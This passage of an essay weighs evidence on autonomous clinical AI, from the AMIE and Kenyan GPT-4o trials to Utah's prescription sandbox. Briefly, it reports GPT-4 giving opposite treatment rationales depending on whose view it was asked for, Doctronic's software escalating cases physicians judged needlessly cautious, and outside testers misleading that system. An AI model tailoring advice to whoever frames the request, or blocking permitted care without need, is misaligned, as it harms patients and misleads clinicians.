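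### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, which now used Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Before the appointment, each patient described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat, which a physician watched live and could stop. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

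The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, though they once had to correct AMIE's statement that a patient's past surgery was still to come. This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. A problem that occurs in 3% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of not appearing. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints.

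Ninety-eight of the patients went on to see a clinician. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of them, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Physicians who did not know the source of each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

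Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient, and most of those who answered a survey had seen AMIE's transcript or summary. The comparison was therefore more like AI alone against AI-assisted clinicians than against unaided ones, and AMIE's performance came fairly close to the clinicians'. However, for about half the patients no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have scored well partly by agreeing with the clinician. Every patient also went on to see a clinician, so the study could not show how patients would have fared with AI alone.

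### AI assistance in Kenyan clinics

A much larger trial did measure what happened to patients, but it tested AI assistance rather than AI alone. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half used a record system in which GPT-4o read their notes during the consultation and advised them on diagnosis and treatment. The others used the same system without GPT-4o.

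Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. Adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers with AI more highly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, found that officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

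*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses the Kenyan trial to answer the *JAMA* essay. Ranji argues that hospitals have learned from decades of quality improvement that better process scores do not necessarily mean better care. Most studies behind the essay measure processes, such as whether AI asked the right questions or followed a guideline. A better diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works better. Ranji is right that the simulated studies did not test whether this happens.

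The trial is not good evidence against AI alone, however, because the clinical officers often did not follow the advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed it fully in 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28%. Supporters of autonomous care could fairly cite this as an example of the problem they describe, in which clinicians disregard good advice from AI.

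But the AI had only what the officers had asked, found and typed, so its good advice about their notes does not show that it could have run the consultation. Treatment also failed in only about 2% of patients in each group, which left little room for any system to help.

### A smart speaker that adjusted insulin

One randomized trial that the essay cites let software act without approval of each decision. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a daily dose of insulin. Half reported their blood sugar to a smart speaker every day, and it told them what dose to take. Clinicians adjusted the others' doses as usual.

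The patients with the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. Fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it during the eight-week trial. At the end, 81% of the speaker group and 25% of the usual-care group had their blood sugar under control. No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

This was autonomous clinical AI with a clinician on the loop, but the speaker followed fixed rules from medical societies, and each patient's clinician chose the target and the instructions for changing the dose. Nayak and colleagues say they did not design the technology to let AI decide the dose independently. The speaker succeeded mainly because it was available every day. It made an average of 7.3 adjustments per patient, compared with 1.6 in the other group. A nurse who phoned daily and applied the same rules might have done equally well, though at a much higher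 cost.

The trial therefore supports a narrower claim than the essay's. Patients can benefit when software carries out a clinician's plan more often than clinicians have time to. The trial doesn't show whether patients benefit from an AI's own judgement, and an older insulin study found no such benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which a system that adapted its advice to each person with type 1 diabetes controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 79% of the system's mealtime recommendations, compared with 94% of the calculator's, so distrust may have hidden a benefit. Algorithm aversion can still be a problem without a doctor, because patients have to decide whether to take the advice.

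### What doctors might add

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte of the American Medical Association insists that physicians must stay in the loop, and doubts that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also denies that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. These claims about what patients want and what medicine is do not address the essay's main claim, that patients may get better treatment from AI alone.

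The AMA's new framework for physicians' role is more relevant. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that it holds physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. The simulated studies did little to test this. But AI can also ask patients about their circumstances and goals, so researchers would have to test whether doctors take better account of them than AI does.

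The physician Robert Wachter expects physicians with AI to provide the highest tier of care, and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". For him to be right about the essay's five tasks, physicians would have to improve the AI's work more than they worsen it. They have rarely done so on written cases. They have a better chance with patients they can examine, so the Boston clinicians' practical plans lend some support to Wachter's view.

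The ranking also depends on what care a patient would otherwise get. The insulin patients who received usual care saw a professional about their diabetes an average of 1.3 times in eight weeks. Physicians who adjusted patients' doses daily might have matched the speaker, but no such service was available.

Prasad thinks the essay's main claim could well be true. He accepts that patients will always need comfort, but points out that a nurse may be better at providing it than an oncologist. He sees little value in arguing about what AI will do when doctors could be debating which treatments to use tomorrow. That is a fair criticism of the 2030 forecast, which nobody can settle by argument. But Emanuel has a practical reason for making the forecast. He told Southwick that health systems will not work out training, liability and payment until they accept that autonomous AI is coming.

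### Is medicine like chess?

Medical Economics compares medicine's possible future with the history of chess. The program Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams.

The comparison shows that a partnership can help for a while and then stop helping. It also counts against the third step of the essay's argument, because if teams kept their advantage after a program had beaten the world champion, then AI can be better than any human and still gain from a human partner. Medicine could go through a similar period, although that period might be short because AI is now improving so fast.

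In chess, a human and an AI working together both see the whole board, so the weaker partner can contribute only judgement. In medicine, a doctor can also press on a painful abdomen or notice that a patient is confused, and this information may help even a far better diagnostician. This role is less secure than it seems, because a nurse, a camera or a blood test could supply much of the same information to an AI that then decides alone.

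Chess programs also proved themselves in complete games against the best opponents. Most of the medical studies are more like chess problems, in which somebody has set up the position and made sure it has a solution. Real patients may leave out the important symptom or fail to take their tablets. To show that AI is superior in medicine as firmly as this was shown in chess, researchers would have to let it treat patients from beginning to end.

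### A trial that could settle the question

Topol proposes randomized trials comparing three kinds of care: AI alone from end to end, clinicians without AI, and clinicians and AI together. The trials would make the same three-way comparison as the complementarity experiments, but with real patients.

A trial of AI alone could start with people who need treatment for high blood pressure. In one group, software would choose and adjust the medicines within safety limits, while doctors watched for emergencies but did not approve each change. In a second, doctors would choose and adjust the medicines unaided. In a third, the software would recommend changes and a doctor would decide. Researchers would record blood pressure, strokes, falls, kidney damage and what patients thought of their care.

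The trial's design could decide its result. The combined group should use a method that has worked well in earlier experiments, or the trial would show only that AI alone does better than a poor way of combining the two. If a doctor has to take over from the AI, researchers should still count that patient in the AI group, because otherwise only the easy cases would be left in it. They should also include patients whom many studies leave out, such as people who cannot use a computer.

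The trial would have to be large if it measured rare harms. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients, as in Kenya, and AI alone is exactly as good as clinicians. To have an 80% chance of showing that AI raises the failure rate by less than half a percentage point, researchers would need about 12,300 patients in each group. They would need far fewer to detect differences in blood pressure, just as 32 patients were enough to reveal the large effect of the insulin speaker.

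Topol does not expect such a trial soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models keep changing. The changing models may be the easier problem to solve. Researchers could test a service and replace its model during the trial, as long as each new version first passes the same safety checks. They would keep assigning patients to all three groups at random, so they could still compare the groups fairly after each update.

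Emanuel told Southwick that few studies take place in real clinics because nobody has settled how to regulate autonomous AI, who is liable for its mistakes or how to pay for it. Regulators have good reason to want evidence from real patients before they approve autonomous AI. A trial with narrow limits, close monitoring and an agreed plan for compensating injured patients could give them that evidence.

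## Are there reasons to keep a human that do not depend on accuracy?

Even if a trial showed that AI alone treated patients better than doctors working with or without it, people might still want to keep humans involved because treatment requires value judgements, somebody must answer for harm, patients want a person to listen to them, and care is a relationship. None of these reasons depends on doctors being more accurate than AI. But they support different human roles, and they give little support to a rule that a doctor must approve every case.

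### When the doctor and the AI disagree

In May 2025, a roundtable in Oxford discussed what should happen when a doctor and an AI disagree. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a hypothetical 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent gut problem. The doctor suspects a gut problem and recommends outpatient follow-up. The AI reports a high probability of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission.

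When a doctor would send a patient home but an AI flags a possible heart attack, the hospital should generally admit the patient if the AI has proved more accurate at this diagnosis. The disagreement is mainly about a fact, and most people would accept a night in hospital to avoid a missed heart attack.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives a harder example. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, recommends close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears bleeding. Medical guidelines give no definite answer. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's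 against bleeding.

Pozzi and colleagues criticise three general rules for such cases. Under the first, the doctor always defers to the AI, which treats accuracy as the only thing that matters. The second gives her the right to overrule it. Many guidelines require this but rarely say when she should use it. Under the third, the hospital asks a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the AI. That takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor might suggest a third treatment. The rule also provides no check when the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

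One recommendation is to find out why the doctor and the AI disagree. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or have different values. Dr Parker might also compromise on a short course of blood thinners. This is not necessarily safer than either recommendation, and it needs its own evidence because it could cause bleeding and still fail to treat the clot.

A more accurate AI would resolve some of these disagreements. If Dr Parker has information that PE-TER lacks, she can enter it and ask for a new recommendation. If they predict different risks of bleeding, past patients' outcomes can show whose predictions are better. But if they agree on the risks and still recommend different treatments, greater accuracy will not resolve the disagreement.

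### Who decides which risk to take?

Even with a perfect forecast of both risks, the patient would still have to decide how much danger from the clot to accept in order to avoid bleeding. An opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram gives a more ordinary example, a patient with knee pain who could have an operation now or try months of physical therapy first. The medical difference between such options is often small or uncertain, so the choice depends largely on what the patient wants from life and what she is willing to go through.

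Software that appears to report only facts can also contain hidden value judgements. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes systems that recommend follow-up if the probability of cancer exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. The doctor sees the recommendation but neither the probability nor the threshold. Patients may want different thresholds, because some most fear a missed cancer while others most want to avoid unnecessary surgery.

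If missing a cancer is *m* times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + *m*). A patient who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad should want follow-up at any probability above 10%. A follow-up threshold of 80% implies that an unnecessary follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer, which few patients would accept.

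One response is to have AI predict and a doctor judge. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists for *AI in medical diagnosis* and favour this division, with the human expert making the final decision. But if the judgement concerns what a patient values, the patient can usually make it, with the AI explaining the options. McDougall (2019) warned in *Computer knows best?* that AI with fixed and hidden values could return medicine to paternalism, in which professionals decide for patients. She also thought AI designed to respond to each patient's values could help patients make their own choices.

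There is some evidence that language models do not yet respond enough to patients' values. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two patients' cases with added statements of the patients' values, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models acknowledged these values every time, but when they rated the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment on a five-point scale, the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Where Basu had predicted a direction, one model's ratings moved that way in only 62.5% of tests. This small pilot did not establish how far the ratings should have moved, and it did not test doctors, who might have responded even less.

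In a larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to discharge a psychiatric patient or hold the patient against their will. Physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But each model usually gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question, even where physicians were divided.

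Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to four principles: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and being fair to everyone. Eight models were within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave the patient's wishes a weight of only 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights are uncertain because they depend on judgements about which principles each option serves. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top-ranked principle changed for half the models, but three of the four models that had been outside the physicians' range were still the furthest from the physicians.

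An opinionated doctor affects only her own patients, who can get a second opinion, but a model could give millions of people the same opinionated advice. Still, a doctor's decision may not reflect the patient's values. Chandak and colleagues cite a study in which physicians' beliefs about treatment explained regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did.

Patients also cannot easily see whose interests an AI has been told to serve. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 considered the case of a short boy with low levels of growth hormone. It recommended treatment when a researcher asked for the view of a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing treatment when asked for the view of an insurance representative. A more capable model would not solve this problem,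 since it might argue for either side more persuasively.

The need for value judgements is a strong reason for humans to control the AI system's aims and standards, including its thresholds and whose interests it serves. It is a weaker reason to have a doctor approve each case, because the patient is already a human in the loop if treatment requires her consent. If she is unconscious, very young or too confused to choose, a relative or somebody else with authority must decide for her. She also cannot decide alone who gets the last intensive care bed, because the choice affects other patients.

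### Who answers for harm?

If an autonomous system harms a patient, it may be unclear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it. But if the machine learns and changes its behaviour, they may be unable to predict what it will do, and blaming them seems unfair. The machine cannot take the blame either, so there is a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

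Requiring a doctor to approve each case may only assign the blame to somebody who had little control, without closing the gap in responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

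One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information from the control room, and managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe.

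The doctor in the earlier example, who confirms 400 prepared renewals in an hour, is in a similar position. She has nine seconds for each, and if 1% are wrong, she will probably sign several bad prescriptions. Her signature is on them even though the company and the hospital designed the work in a way that made the errors hard to catch.

The public might well blame the clinician for an error made with AI. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026) surveyed 2,093 adults on whom they would hold most responsible if a professional used AI to read a scan and a problem was missed. Of these, 34% chose the professional, 24% the hospital or NHS trust that introduced the AI, 10% the regulators, and 6% the company that developed the AI. Another 20% would not single anyone out. Blaming the professional could be fair if she had a real chance to spot the problem, but respondents were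 not told whether she had.

A hospital or company can answer for harm instead, by compensating the patient, investigating what happened and changing the system. Matthias's argument does not excuse it. If a hospital knows that an AI is wrong in one case in a hundred, it can foresee that some patients will be harmed, even if it cannot predict which ones. It can fairly be held responsible for choosing to use the system anyway.

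Organisations can also evade responsibility, for example if the hospital and the developer blame each other. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) warns that it becomes unclear who bears clinical responsibility when physicians rely on algorithms they cannot verify. Pozzi and colleagues argue that somebody should be able to give patients the reasons for a treatment. The hospital therefore needs a named person who can obtain the records, explain the decision as far as possible and suspend the system. That person can also apologise to a bereaved family, even without having approved the treatment.

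The need for responsibility therefore supports keeping humans in control of aims and standards, and giving patients a person they can ask for an explanation. It also supports having a doctor approve each case, but only if she has enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm she must answer for. Legal liability, covered in the next section, does not always follow this principle.

### What do patients want?

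Surveys suggest that many patients want to know that AI is involved, to speak to a person about its decision, or to refuse AI altogether, although their answers depend on the task.

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. About 80% thought that a provider should tell them if AI analysed a scan, made a diagnosis or explained laboratory results. Fewer thought so for taking notes (72%), ordering refills (64%) and scheduling appointments (56%). 63% wanted more say over whether providers used AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with how much say they had. Patients cannot object to AI use they don't know about, and 46% were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

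In the British survey, between 58% and 63% of respondents wanted advance notice and a chance to opt out for each of four uses of AI: suggesting diagnoses from test results, writing up appointments, checking medical images and deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment. King's College London notes that the NHS does not have to offer an opt-out when AI helps clinicians provide direct care.

The researchers also asked participants whether they would trust an AI system or a doctor more to get the right outcome. For half the participants, they described the doctor as at the end of a long and busy shift.

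| Task | Trust a doctor more | Trust a tired doctor more | Trust AI more than a doctor | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| Setting priorities in an emergency department | 65% | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| Predicting the risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% | 13% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | 17% | 24% |

Trust in doctors thus depends partly on how well people expect them to perform, but accuracy does not seem to be the only concern. Asked when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review, 36% said that a professional would always have to review the decision. 23% chose "once AI has been proven as accurate" as professionals, 23% chose "more accurate", and 27% would accept this for minor or non-urgent conditions. People could choose several answers,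 so these groups may overlap.

The survey also asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Of the respondents, 55% wanted a second doctor to review it before any decision, and 26% wanted their own doctor to decide. Only 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves, and 7% wanted to follow the AI if evidence showed that it was more accurate for that type of case. Because the question was about a diagnosis, these answers don't show that patients would want to leave value judgements to doctors too. A patient may want experts to decide whether she has a clot but still want to choose how to treat it.

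People's behaviour suggests less resistance to AI than their stated views do. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of US adults were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had relied on it for important health decisions without consulting a professional. Pew Research Center (2026) found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. This may be because people mind AI less when they choose it themselves.

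Surveys of what people want do not establish what hospitals owe them. A supporter of autonomous care could say that an AI can respond to an objection, take account of new information and change its recommendation, perhaps more patiently than a busy doctor. If the AI is more accurate, having a person reconsider its recommendation may also lead to worse care. But patients are already allowed to refuse treatment that would help them, and a competent adult can reasonably accept a higher risk of error to have a person decide.

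Respecting this choice need not reduce accuracy much. In the earlier example, a doctor's review of 1,000 cases raises the number of errors from 10 to about 25. If only 50 patients asked for her review, and their cases were no more likely than others to contain errors, there would be about 11 errors. There could be even fewer if patients asked for review mostly when something was wrong.

Patients' wish to be heard is a reason to keep a human available on request, with the power to change the decision. It does not entitle one patient to insist on human review for everybody else. The right to refuse AI also has limits, because a patient who opts out of AI triage still has to wait in a queue with other people, and an emergency department may have no doctor free at night. A hospital that promises human care must also pay for enough clinicians who can work without AI.

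### Care as a relationship

Many people value a doctor's attention for its own sake. Axios reports that the American Medical Association's framework lists human connection among physicians' enduring responsibilities, alongside clinical judgement and stewardship of technology. In the British survey, 49% of respondents (58% of women and 39% of men) expected AI to worsen patients' personal relationships with their healthcare providers over the next ten years.

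Dr Parker's patient shows why the relationship can matter. The patient is choosing between two frightening risks and may want to talk to somebody who understands the fear of bleeding and will still be there if the choice turns out badly. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, patients come for more than a cure. They may also want to understand their illness and feel seen and heard by their provider.

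However, the person who provides this care does not have to choose or approve the treatment. A nurse could sit with the patient while PE-TER explains the options. Many encounters, such as routine prescription renewals, involve little personal relationship. Some people also find a machine easier to talk to. Among British adults who had used chatbots for health advice, 25% named anonymity as one of their three main reasons, and 10% named discomfort about talking to a professional.

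AI could even improve relationships with patients by giving clinicians more time. When the British researchers asked half their participants to choose, 54% thought it more important for AI to free up clinicians' time than to save the NHS money, and 24% thought the opposite. But people have to decide what the extra time is for, and if a hospital used it to book more appointments, patients would get no more attention than before.

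A human companion who cannot influence treatment can offer only limited help. If a patient tells a nurse they fear bleeding and the nurse cannot get anyone to reconsider the blood thinner, the conversation may comfort the patient but will not change their care. The nurse should be able to pause a non-urgent treatment and have the decision reviewed. She would not need to approve every treatment, and would intervene only when she or the patient saw a reason to.

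Providing a human only when patients ask for one is not always enough, because frightened or confused patients may not ask and others may not want to seem difficult. For psychological therapy, or for telling patients that they are dying, hospitals should offer a person from the start and let patients choose AI instead if they prefer it.

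## Where may AI already act without a doctor's approval, and who answers for it?

AI already does a few clinical jobs without a doctor approving each result. It screens eyes for diabetic damage and reports some normal chest X-rays. Utah has agreed to let several companies work towards the same arrangement for prescriptions.

### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the patient needs new ones or a specialist's examination. The FDA limited the system to adults not already diagnosed with retinopathy. People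 who have symptoms such as floaters, or who have had eye surgery, should go straight to a specialist. The manufacturer must report serious injuries to the FDA.

The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A specialist might have caught some of the cases it missed, but many patients never see one. In a later trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. However, only 64% of the patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist.

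ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists report the rest. Before a hospital lets it report alone, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old X-rays, and radiologists then check its reports for a trial period.

Danish researchers tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), whereas the hospitals' radiologists had reported an abnormality in about 72% of them. The software achieved this by being so cautious that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reports. It also called ten abnormal X-rays normal, so about 8% of its "normal" reports were wrong. Most patients in this sample had an abnormal X-ray, so that share would probably be lower in a healthier group.

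### A human still reads mammograms

In the main trials of AI in breast screening, a radiologist still reads every scan. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each one. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones. This found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 with double reading).

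Denmark's Capital Region introduced a similar arrangement into routine screening in 2021, and a British trial planned for nearly 700,000 women is testing AI in place of one of the two readers. This is good evidence that AI can replace a second radiologist for most women. To decide whether low-risk scans need a radiologist at all, researchers would have to count the cancers radiologists find in those scans and the healthy women they recall.

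### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state can set a rule aside for one company and one product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The first clinical use was Doctronic's renewal service, whose terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties had signed it by late October 2025.

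The woman whose kidney test is overdue would first have to prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The software would check Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. It would then ask why she takes the tablets and whether they work, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in her health and laboratory tests. If her answers fitted clinical guidelines, it would approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It would refer her to a physician if the answers conflicted, the case was too complex, or Surescripts showed a different dose. She could also ask for a physician at any point.

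The agreement excludes new medicines, changed doses and controlled substances, and it limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and send it to a Doctronic physician if it worries them.

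A lot depends on what the woman remembers about her last kidney test. In May 2026, officials considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of such access against the information prescribers routinely have when they renew. This comparison is fair because a doctor renewing a prescription between appointments may not look far into the record either, though the doctor can open it if something seems odd. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

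The agreement moves physicians from in the loop to on the loop in phases. Once the reviews before and after release described earlier are complete, physicians would check a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter. Another AI model judges every conversation for safety. The company reports to the state each month, and the state must audit it. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic samples only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review each of the first 1,000 cases in that phase.

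### The first results

Doctronic's data cover the first five months, when a physician still had to authorize every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

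These percentages work out to about 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 satisfied neither physician. If the software had been acting alone, those 22 would have gone to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist might have stopped them. The 97% figure also favours the software, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. The second physician might have found new problems in the renewals that the first had approved.

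When the software escalated a case for clinical reasons, physicians agreed with it 69% of the time and thought it too cautious in the other 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This might spare patients needless delays, but a system that refers fewer cases will probably also approve more bad renewals. Doctronic should therefore have to show that a retuned version is safe, since the earlier reviews tested a more cautious one.

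The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. That is reassuring only if the reviewers would notice the errors that matter most. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents. The reported disagreements between the software and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

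Most of the evidence from the best-known example of autonomous prescribing is about supervised prescribing. The pilot was still in its first phase when the agreement's original term ended in October 2026.

### A test that careless reviewers make easier

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. The software may not renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 decisions before release and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after release and must agree with more than 99%.

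Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Doctronic's first reviewers questioned 9% of the renewals it recommended, or about 22 in 250. If both companies count disagreements in the same way, Doctronic's early system would have failed the test Legion must pass by a wide margin.

Strict thresholds are useful, but careless approvals inflate the measured agreement between physicians and the AI, just as they do in training data. A physician who works for the company may also know that each objection brings it closer to missing the threshold. The state could instead use independent reviewers and check them by planting errors in the cases they review.

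Even perfect reviewers could not rule out rare harm in so few cases. If they found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 renewals without one, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. At that rate, a service renewing 100,000 prescriptions a year would make about 240 dangerous errors annually, which is a good reason to keep auditing a system after it has passed.

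### From renewals to first prescriptions

A prescription renewal relies on a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. In September 2026, Utah went further and let Nolla Health start a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The patient sends photographs of her face and answers structured questions, and the software chooses from treatments that clinicians approved in advance. The pilot is limited to adults whose acne is not severe and to medicines applied to the skin.

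ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but this figure comes from the company.

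Utah has also approved another renewal service, August AI, and Expect Fitness, which will design exercises for women's pelvic floor problems. Neither had started by early October. In its slides, the state mentions about 40 further proposals and asks the medical board to help assess them.

The board used to be less involved. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that the state had not consulted it and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviewed every refill.

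That reply does not fully answer the board. A renewal can be correct on the day and still postpone a visit at which a doctor would have found a better drug. A physician who reviews renewals one at a time may not notice this, but the people who run the system can limit renewals between visits, as the agreement does. The state and the board have since formed a working group, and new clinical proposals now go to it before approval.

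Outside experts also disagree about the experiment. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls it a "flawed regulatory playbook". Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, thinks it deserves careful analysis because it responds to real problems. Renewals are unpaid work for overburdened prescribers, and many patients cannot easily get to a doctor. Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, is also on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI.

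### What the permitted tasks have in common

| Task | What the software may do alone | What it must leave to people | How people monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Refer the patient or recommend a test in 12 months | Patients with symptoms or known retinopathy, and unreadable photographs | Reports of serious injuries to the FDA |
| Chest X-rays | Report an X-ray as normal | Every X-ray that might be abnormal | Radiologists check its reports before it works alone |
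| Doctronic renewals, in later phases | Renew a listed medicine at the same dose | New medicines, changed doses, controlled substances and complex cases | Physicians review cases afterwards, then a sample |
| Nolla acne treatment, in later stages | Choose an approved skin treatment | Severe acne and medicines taken by mouth | Physicians review cases daily, then a weekly sample |

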